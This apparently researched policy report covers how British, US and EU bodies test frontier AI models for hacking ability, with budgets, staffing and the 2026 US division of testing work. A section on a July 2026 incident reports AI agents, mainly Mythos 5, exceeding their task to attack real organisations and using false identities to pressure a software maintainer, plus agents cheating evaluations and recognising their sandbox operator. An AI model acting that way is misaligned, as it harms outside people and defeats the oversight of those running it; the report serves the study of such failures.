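# Government Technical Capacity to Evaluate Frontier AI Security Risks

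## What a cyber-capability evaluation requires, and who runs them

A cyber-capability evaluation is a structured test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Governments run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They want the results before or soon after release, because the skill that helps defenders find and repair flaws also helps attackers break in. The subject became a higher political priority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear of misuse. OpenAI and other developers have since released models with similar abilities, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

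Two public bodies test frontier models as a main part of their work. In Britain, this is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST traces to a 2023 executive order. The Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST's page, and this report uses CAISSI for all periods.

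### From access to briefing

Testers first need access to the model. If it is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the underlying parameters, they can download it and run it on their own hardware. For an unreleased closed model, they need the developer's consent and usually a special version of the product. Commercial models refuse many requests to write attack code, so a test of the retail version partly measures refusals. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If testers reach the model through the company's servers, the company can in principle see the questions, which is a problem for a classified test. The CAISI agreements allow testing in classified environments. These arrangements require people to negotiate them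 and security engineers to keep an unreleased model from leaking.

The simplest evaluation task is capture-the-flag, a self-contained hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, so a script can check the answer. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* reports more than 80 automated evaluations, covering vulnerability research, reconnaissance and the development of tools and malware. The hardest require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. Other tests isolate one stage of an attack. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether the model can develop a complete exploit for it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used this benchmark to test a Chinese model.

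A cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts an attack of many steps, takes more work to build and run. AISI's agenda listed ranges that imitate company networks and industrial control systems among its next projects. Security researchers are needed to write good tasks, because the flaw has to be realistic and the solution must not already be online, where the model may have been trained on it. Infrastructure engineers build the machines and restore them to the same state after each attempt. Scoring is also difficult, because if only complete success counts, a model that completes nine of ten steps gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists measuring partial progress on hard tasks as part of the centre's design work.

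A model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and lets it try again. Its score can depend heavily on the quality of that software, the prompts and the computing budget. Testers call the work of getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", and it is mostly a job for machine-learning engineers. Weak elicitation leads testers to underestimate what a model can do, which gives false reassurance. AISI found that its rapid automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities, so it adds "expert probing", in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work on the model by hand, before and after release, to see how far it can get and how little human help it needs.

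Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next. A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of 26 per cent, since at that rate ten straight failures occur about one time in twenty. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. At 10 per cent per attempt, twenty independent attempts have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one success. Extra runs use more computing time, and evaluators need statisticians to decide how many a comparison requires and whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers put 95 per cent confidence intervals around their exploit results.

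Someone has to watch the agents (models that act through such software, step by step) while they run. An agent told to break into a simulated company will use whatever connections it finds, and if the range has a path to the internet, it may attack a real company's machine next. Infrastructure and security staff are jointly responsible for containment. NIST now has a document of key practices for incident readiness that covers evaluation as well as training.

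Afterwards, the testers read the transcripts, which log every command and reply. They check whether the agent succeeded only because it found a published solution or tricked the scoring script, or failed only because a machine in the range was down or the model refused to continue. CAISI's research post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* discusses the false successes. Identifying these cases requires someone who can follow an attack line by line and knows how language models tend to behave. AISI has planned to automate part of the reading and to sort failures by type.

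None of this yet answers officials' question of who could now do what to whom. AISI draws up harmful scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority for cyber defence, and other security partners, then works out which abilities a model would need for each. It has also planned to calibrate tasks against human performance, and to compare what less skilled people achieve with an AI model to what they achieve with the internet alone. CAISSI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for such "uplift" studies. Intelligence knowledge matters most at this stage, because the meaning of a score depends on which attackers exist and what currently holds them back. The end product is often a short memo or briefing, and it takes a separate skill to write one that officials can act on and that doesn't overstate the evidence.

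Few people can do more than one or two of these jobs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a relatively small number of technical experts, almost all of them in the private sector. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* calls the skills of people who work across AI and security extremely scarce, and reports that some agencies with important roles have only a handful of AI staff or fewer. Neither organisation gives a count, and Horizon runs fellowships that place such people in government, so it has an interest in describing a shortage. The shortage probably arises because people learn the two skills in different places. They learn offensive security by breaking into systems, in security firms or in military and intelligence units. They learn to get the most out of a frontier model by working with one every day, ideally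 at a company that builds them. Few people do both, knowledge of models becomes outdated with each new generation, and AI companies want the same people for their own tests.

### The agencies

AISI tests models before and after release and has close ties to British intelligence. According to its *About* page, its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and AISI has priority access to public supercomputers. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the British counterparts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) have said they had access to Mythos through AISI.

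CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for AI companies on testing, and it leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. On 30 September 2026, NIST's careers page listed all six CAISI teams, including cyber, as not hiring.

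The NSA handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, and Horizon judges that it has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent. Its AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations. In August 2026 the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to "all the models", but he did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" can mean use through a company's service, a copy inside a government environment, or use for security tests of classified networks.

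The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and advises critical industries, has mostly received test results rather than run tests itself. In April 2026 it had no access to Mythos Preview, while the NSA and CAISI did, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Treasury, which has experience protecting the financial sector, became involved more recently. Horizon found little public information on which Treasury offices would do the work or what capacity they have.

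The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have supercomputers, classified facilities and a large scientific workforce. In 2024 the department and Anthropic ran the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The defence side has federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Mingyan Liu proposed these centres as independent assessors of frontier models in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a role the current US scheme does not give them.

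Unlike the others, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### How the United States split the work in June 2026

In May 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that US spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. Nextgov/FCW also covered the dispute in *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). Two presidential documents then divided the work. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The companion directive for the national security agencies is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the Council on Foreign Relations dates to 5 June.

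| Body | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Builds the classified benchmark with the NSA and CISA; forms a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Coordinates on a strategy for AI risk |
| NSA | Builds the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA; its director designates covered frontier models | Forms security partnerships with companies; submits test methods |
| CISA | Builds the benchmark with the Treasury and the NSA; advises on designation | No task of its own |
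| Commerce (NIST and CAISSI) | Advises on the benchmark and the voluntary framework | No task |
| Energy and its laboratories | No task | Helps plan secure computing and an AI test range; joins the company partnerships |

A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold on a classified benchmark. The three lead agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST, among others, on the benchmark. On designation, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence representatives, but need not consult Commerce. The centre, which has done more than 40 evaluations, therefore has an advisory role in designing the test but no guaranteed role in the decision.

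The text is somewhat unclear about who sets the threshold. The three agencies are to "determine the threshold", but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. Liu takes it to mean both, and objects that one official then sets the standard and verifies models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. If it means only the verdict, the three agencies set the standard together and the objection is somewhat weaker, though outsiders still cannot check classified work.

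The order's benchmark measures what a model could do for an attacker, while most of the testing in NSPM-11 is meant to establish whether AI that the national security agencies themselves use is secure and reliable. The memorandum gave the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for that testing. It also provides for joint red-team exercises (simulated attacks) with willing companies, an AI test range if Congress funds it, and a reserve of outside experts. Commerce is not among its fifteen addressees. The two kinds of testing compete for the same people.

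CAISSI's place in this arrangement is unsettled. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) addressed reports that officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Yet on 23 July the centre published the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI, and it has also published one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in mid-June. Both models are Chinese. In August the White House told major developers that open-weight models would stay outside the new testing programme. A rough division may therefore be forming in which CAISSI reports openly on Chinese models while the NSA tests closed American ones in secret, though two published assessments are thin evidence for it.

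### Access by consent, and the EU's exception

British and US testers see unreleased models because the developers let them. AISI has no statutory right to demand a model, and describes its early access as part of its close collaborations with AI companies. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda.

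Executive Order 14409 keeps access voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order says it creates no mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and the order invokes none. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment for designation. Without the developer's help, though, the NSA would presumably have to wait until it could obtain the model some other way, so its result would come late.

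How free the choice is in practice is disputed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, points to two events in June 2026 in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. Both events concern release rather than test access, but they give developers good reason to cooperate with testers. Pressure on developers can also interrupt the testers' own access, as it did when parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute.

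The terms of the voluntary framework are secret. The White House completed it by early August and decided not to publish it, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September and when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would severely affect AISI, since most of the leading closed models come from American companies.

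The EU has a legal right of inspection that British and US testers lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it may demand access through the developer's interface or further technical means, including source code. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. It is unclear whether these powers give evaluators more time to test models before release, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer could rely on that exemption to refuse access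 to an unreleased model.

### What counts as capacity

For these bodies, capacity means having enough people with the right skills, access to the model, and sufficient computing power to finish an evaluation while the result is still useful. All three are necessary. A team of excellent machine-learning engineers lacks capacity if nobody on it can write an exploit. CISA lacked capacity in April 2026, regardless of its staff's skills, because it had no access to the model then under discussion.

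The time limit for an evaluation depends on the decision it informs. Under the US order, evaluators have at most 30 days before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once the developer has published it, but defenders can still use a result that arrives a few weeks later to decide which kinds of flaw to repair first. A team that needs three months may therefore be able to do research but not to advise on a release.

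## What governments' own tests have shown, and one that went wrong

A finished evaluation is the most direct evidence of capacity, because a public body cannot complete one without people, access and computing power. AISI has a long public record of such work, and its April 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview is well documented.

### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI (2026) dated its results 13 April. The testers began with capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to expert. On the harder levels, they averaged each model's results over five runs, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens per run. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the budget limits how much a model can read and write in a run.) Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its expert-level attempts,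 according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

The testers then put the model into "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company network, where it had to carry out a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

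Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The average number of steps completed is more informative because it gives credit for partial progress.

Each attempt on the range was limited to 100 million tokens. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so AISI expects it to do better with more. AISI later reported in a blog post that raising such limits changes how capable models look and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. The April figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

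The range was also easier than many real targets because it had no human defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a way in, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the office-computing part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

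AISI did not publish the date on which testing began, and it presumably had the model before the announcement, so the six days don't show how long the work took. Anthropic was then restricting Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). The results were more useful because officials had them well before anyone had to decide about a wider release.

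### Models outgrow the ranges

AISI soon tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, The Decoder reported. The "Cooling Tower" result is the clearer sign of progress, because no earlier model had finished that range. Successes on "The Last Ones" rose from three to six, but if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big in the later version's favour nearly one time in five.

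Models progressed quickly on AISI's two custom-built ranges. The institute's blog lists a study of seven models on them between 19 February and 23 March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of the ranges from start to end, and by late May at the latest, a model had completed both.

A range that the best models can finish is still useful for ranking weaker ones, but it becomes less useful for the models that governments worry about most. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It had the same problem with its set of shorter tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a job, in human working time, a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos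 Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder, and did so well on the tasks that AISI could no longer measure them reliably.

This means that teams need staff to build new ranges continually. If a team takes six months to design and build a range, a doubling time of 4.7 months implies that models will be able to handle tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time it is ready. That rate comes from the shorter tasks and may not apply to whole networks, but the team still has to make the range much harder than current models can handle.

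The next ranges will also need people with different backgrounds. AISI plans to add active monitoring, real-time incident response and endpoint detection, which is software that looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers. Specialists in these areas have usually spent their careers defending networks, while people who write capture-the-flag tasks tend to come from the attacking side. Comparing models with humans will also take more expert time. An expert can work through a 20-hour attack in half a week, but a month-long attack would occupy a scarce expert for a month to produce a single measurement.

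Cheaper tests can only partly replace tests on running systems. The security firm XBOW ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and found that the model performed worse without access to a running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. The Decoder reports that many weaknesses appear only through configuration or interactions between individually secure components. Someone therefore has to build and maintain running systems for these tests.

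Some evidence suggests that AISI finds this slow. In February 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described the institute's move from public hacking exercises to custom ranges with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. Fourteen months later, the ranges in the Mythos Preview evaluation still had no defensive tools. AISI may have better ranges that it has not published, and the talk described an approach rather than a delivery schedule. Even so, the delay suggests that designing good ranges is easier than finding the labour to build them.

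AISI has reduced the labour in other parts of the job. One of its recent tools stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another helps people follow an agent's work through long transcripts. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's general testing framework. A small institute can borrow this software and save months of engineering. The ranges themselves are harder to share because they lose much of their value once they are public.

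### CAISSI's mostly hidden output

CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations is hard to compare with these results, because a brief check of one model and ten long attempts at a 32-step attack could each count as one evaluation. The count shows that the centre was active, but on its own it is a poor measure of how thorough the work was.

In late 2024, under its first name, the centre worked with AISI to evaluate Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published detailed results. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biological and cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The centre's more recent public work has concentrated on Chinese models. In the June 2026 letter, Senator Budd's office cited the centre's evaluations of DeepSeek models from September 2025 and May 2026, and credited it with exposing significant security vulnerabilities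 in them. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, according to AISI's blog.

These reports are good evidence that CAISI's staff can run cyber tests and write them up. They are weaker evidence about its work on the models that matter most to the new US programme, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and CAISI could test them without the developer's cooperation.

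In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing continued. The letter from Senator Budd's office cites a 9 June *Wall Street Journal* report on the order and asks the White House to let the centre publish where possible. The Kimi K3 assessment came out about six weeks after that report, so either the order exempted Chinese models or officials relaxed it.

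Transformer, a news site on AI policy, also looked at what developers say about outside testers in their system cards, which are public reports on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute has been better at finding them.

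The missing credit may have other explanations. Companies write the cards and choose whom to credit. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more than two weeks after the publication halt was reported, so the halt could explain the missing credit. CAISI may also have passed its findings to other agencies in classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess. The two bodies may also have been looking for different things, since a team that attacks a model's safeguards will find more flaws to list than a team that measures hacking ability.

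Because of the same secrecy, outsiders can't confirm that the 40 evaluations were any good. The cards are fair evidence that AISI gives developers more findings they can publish, but poor evidence of how skilled CAISI's staff are. Transformer, which mainly criticises the centre's lack of influence, reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the model offline, and the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

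### The incident of July 2026

AISI has also been open about a serious failure of its own. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The main account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The testers ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. They gave the agents open internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. In 10 runs, agents went beyond their task, and AISI counted 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

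In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on the vigilance of the people the agents approached.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation while it ran, and it noticed the behaviour three days after it started. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. A timeline of the worst case, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced from the technical report, covers about 34 hours (Willison, 2026).

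Several mistakes contributed. In some runs the testers had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent worked from the false premise that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so this can't be the whole explanation. Out-Law, citing the technical report, noted that no one had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had also decided to leave internet access open when models were less capable and it judged the risk acceptable. It admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved.

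Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without restrictions on network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI says in its defence that open access and disabled filters have been common practice in frontier evaluations. But it also says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which weakens that defence considerably because it shows the institute knew how to restrict an agent's access.

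### Staffing, design or the pace of progress

AISI does not blame the failure on a shortage of staff. This is weak evidence that staffing played no part, because a public body explaining its own failure might avoid mentioning a shortage, and the report does not give the number of people who worked on the evaluation. Comparing AISI with other testers is more helpful.

Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, had a similar incident. According to OpenAI, someone had connected Irregular's test environment to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into a real website that it treated as part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two testing organisations disclosed such cases on the same day in August. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents of their own. Private employers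 are free of civil service pay scales and hiring rules, so staffing problems specific to government cannot explain all of these incidents, though a shortage of such specialists across the field could.

AISI also had much of the relevant knowledge already. According to its blog, its engineers had published a warning in April that an agent inside one of their sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who a human operator was, despite their countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, another AISI team reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber-capability evaluations. The institute also had guidelines that advised fitting the controls to each test. But it seems that nobody had the job of applying all this to a particular evaluation before it ran. The public record doesn't show whether that was a fault of procedure or whether the people who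 might have done it were busy.

The pace of progress clearly played a part. Five of the seven models caused no trouble in the same exercise, though weaker models may have given up sooner. AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, which makes it less likely that the July set-up alone caused the behaviour.

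In a post on that research, AISI (2026) nevertheless insisted that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave. By that standard, the immediate cause was the environment's poor design. Rapid progress in AI explains why a design that was tolerable with older models failed with newer ones. Understaffing may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

The incident suggests that someone senior enough to stop a test must reopen old risk decisions whenever a stronger model arrives, a job that is easy to leave out of a staffing plan. Such reviews may soon be needed more often. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several risk management practices. On 30 November the Prime Minister read to MPs from a letter in which AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there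 is evidence this is speeding up development (Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

An outside review might have settled some of these questions. AISI said in August that it planned to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on a third-party review, and that the two were still discussing its scope. The posts listed on AISI's blog up to 26 October include no result. The published explanations therefore come mostly from AISI and Anthropic, which did its own analysis, and both have an interest in how others see the incident.

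### Repairs, then 17 days without new models

AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, and new designs that assume a model may try to exceed its task. It also promised to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route and to search past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made the three main changes and could resume most evaluation activity.

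The repairs took about nine weeks and occupied several AISI teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's riskiest tests were still on hold on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of its own cyber scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model at that level can discover new vulnerabilities in a range of well-defended products and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance.

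In another test, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in which other AI models simulated every response from the outside world, so it could not reach anything real. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it, according to OpenAI's system card, as reported in Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. An explicit prohibition might therefore have prevented much of the trouble in July. The comparison is loose, though, because Astra is a different model and often suspected that its surroundings were simulated.

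If the results were in the system card from its first day, AISI designed a safe substitute and completed about 1,000 runs within only roughly five weeks of the incident. The test measured whether Astra respects limits, but officials also need to know how well it can attack. AISI's blog lists no new cyber-capability score for any frontier model between the incident and 26 October, though the institute may have shared results privately with ministers or developers.

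AISI then lost access to new models, a problem its staff could not fix. In late September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. The developers restored access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who point out that only legislation could give AISI a right to it.

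The interruption overlapped with the end of the repairs. For part of those 17 days, AISI had specialists, funding and a newly secured test environment but still could not examine new models before release. Hiring more people would not have changed that. Seventeen days is also more than half of the 30-day access period in the US order.

The request would also have made British testing dependent on American staffing. If AISI had to wait for US agencies to finish, a shortage of evaluators at those agencies would delay AISI's results, however well staffed AISI was. Developers restored access this time, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will have access.

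### From published tests to capacity

A published evaluation shows that an organisation could do that work at least once, and a series of them gives some indication of its pace. Between 13 April and late May 2026, AISI released cyber results on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview. It can therefore handle about three major tests in six weeks, at least when it already has the ranges and the developers cooperate. Outsiders cannot make a comparable estimate for CAISSI without dates and descriptions of its evaluations, and the NSA's classified benchmark will give them even less to count.

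AISI has not published how many people tested Mythos Preview or how many hours they spent. The Decoder reported that XBOW used ten experts for its own test of the model, which gives a rough idea of the scale, although a government may need more or fewer people than a company studying a product for its own purposes. AISI's publications also partly reflect the capacity of its partners, since it worked with Irregular to study how larger token budgets affect cyber results.

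Published work is also slow to reveal that an institute has lost capacity. A range keeps producing results after the people who built it resign, so the loss becomes visible only when models outgrow the range and its replacement is late. Even then the cause is uncertain. AISI published no capability scores in the autumn, which could have been because of the repairs, the withheld models or a decision to report privately, none of which is a shortage of staff. Finding out whether an institute could test two major releases in the same month, or keep working after losing its best range designer, requires looking at its budget, its staff numbers and who has left.

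## Money, staff numbers and departures at the AI institutes

AISI has several times the money and staff of CAISI, and the British government has promised it more. The published figures are only a rough guide to testing capacity, because they cover whole institutes and cyber testing is only part of their work.

### AISI's budget

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, but that figure seems to be out of date. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), planned £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. DSIT (2025) described the later sums as enough to "maintain current operations". The £60 million is flat in cash terms, so with inflation at 2 per cent a year, it would buy in 2029/30 what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

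DSIT also warned that actual spending may differ from the plan, and that it may move money away from programmes that underspend. AISI competes for scarce specialists. If it could not fill its posts, it would underspend and might then lose the money it needed to keep recruiting.

So far the government has moved to increase AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), issued four days before the October Budget, lists an additional £120 million for AISI. It gives no period for this money, although it lists another item in the same package, on AI and jobs, as a sum per year. If the money is spread over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it would add £40 million a year and take AISI's annual funding to about £100 million. If it also covers the current year, the total would be about £90 million a year.

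The Treasury wants the new money to support research and technical standards as well as testing, so not all of it will pay for testers. AISI also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and it employs policy, operations and strategy staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, which would require ministers to widen its mandate. But they warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and advise it not to become a research funder.

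The same package may make hiring harder. It includes £70 million for a new centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" based on AI agents. Together they cost slightly more than AISI's increase. Both will presumably need people who understand AI as well as computer security, although £25 million of the Shield's funding is for outside companies and innovators.

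### Growth since 2023

AISI was founded in November 2023. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. If it started with none, it added a net three to four technical staff a month. That is fast for a public body that pays less than its competitors, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this growth among AISI's successes.

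If AISI's budget rises from £60 million to £100 million and its technical staff grows in proportion, it will need about 67 more people. At its past rate of growth, hiring them would take about a year and a half, and they would then need time to learn the job. The extra funding announced in October therefore probably added little to AISI's capacity in 2026.

Growth figures do not show how many people left. An institute that hires 40 people and loses none grows by as much as one that hires 70 and loses 30, but the second has to train 30 more newcomers and has lost whatever the 30 who left knew. DSIT's summary of the year mentions AISI's growth but not its departures.

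Department-wide indicators are a poor guide to staffing at AISI. During the year DSIT closed a principal risk about its resilience, which it had tracked through signs such as absence, productivity and demand for wellbeing support, and this suggests that the department as a whole was not in a staffing crisis. But DSIT also includes the Government Digital Service and the body that extends broadband coverage, so AISI could lose half its cyber team without much effect on these indicators.

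### New leaders at AISI

Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, became interim director of AISI in September 2025. That December, in *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) praised the team he had joined "only a few months ago". By late November 2026, AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

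Jade Leung stepped down as AISI's full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the move to personal circumstances. She had helped to set up AISI and build its technical research, and she was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the announcement, the government promised to appoint a new adviser but did not name a new chief technology officer.

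AISI thus lost a full-time technical leader just as it was finishing its repairs after the July incident and while the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from it. She will still give strategic advice as vice-chair, so AISI keeps some of her knowledge, but somebody else has to decide each day which tests to run and which risks to accept.

### CAISSI's money and the six teams that were not hiring

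CAISSI receives $10 million a year from Congress. It also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The loan covers two years, so Transformer put the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million.

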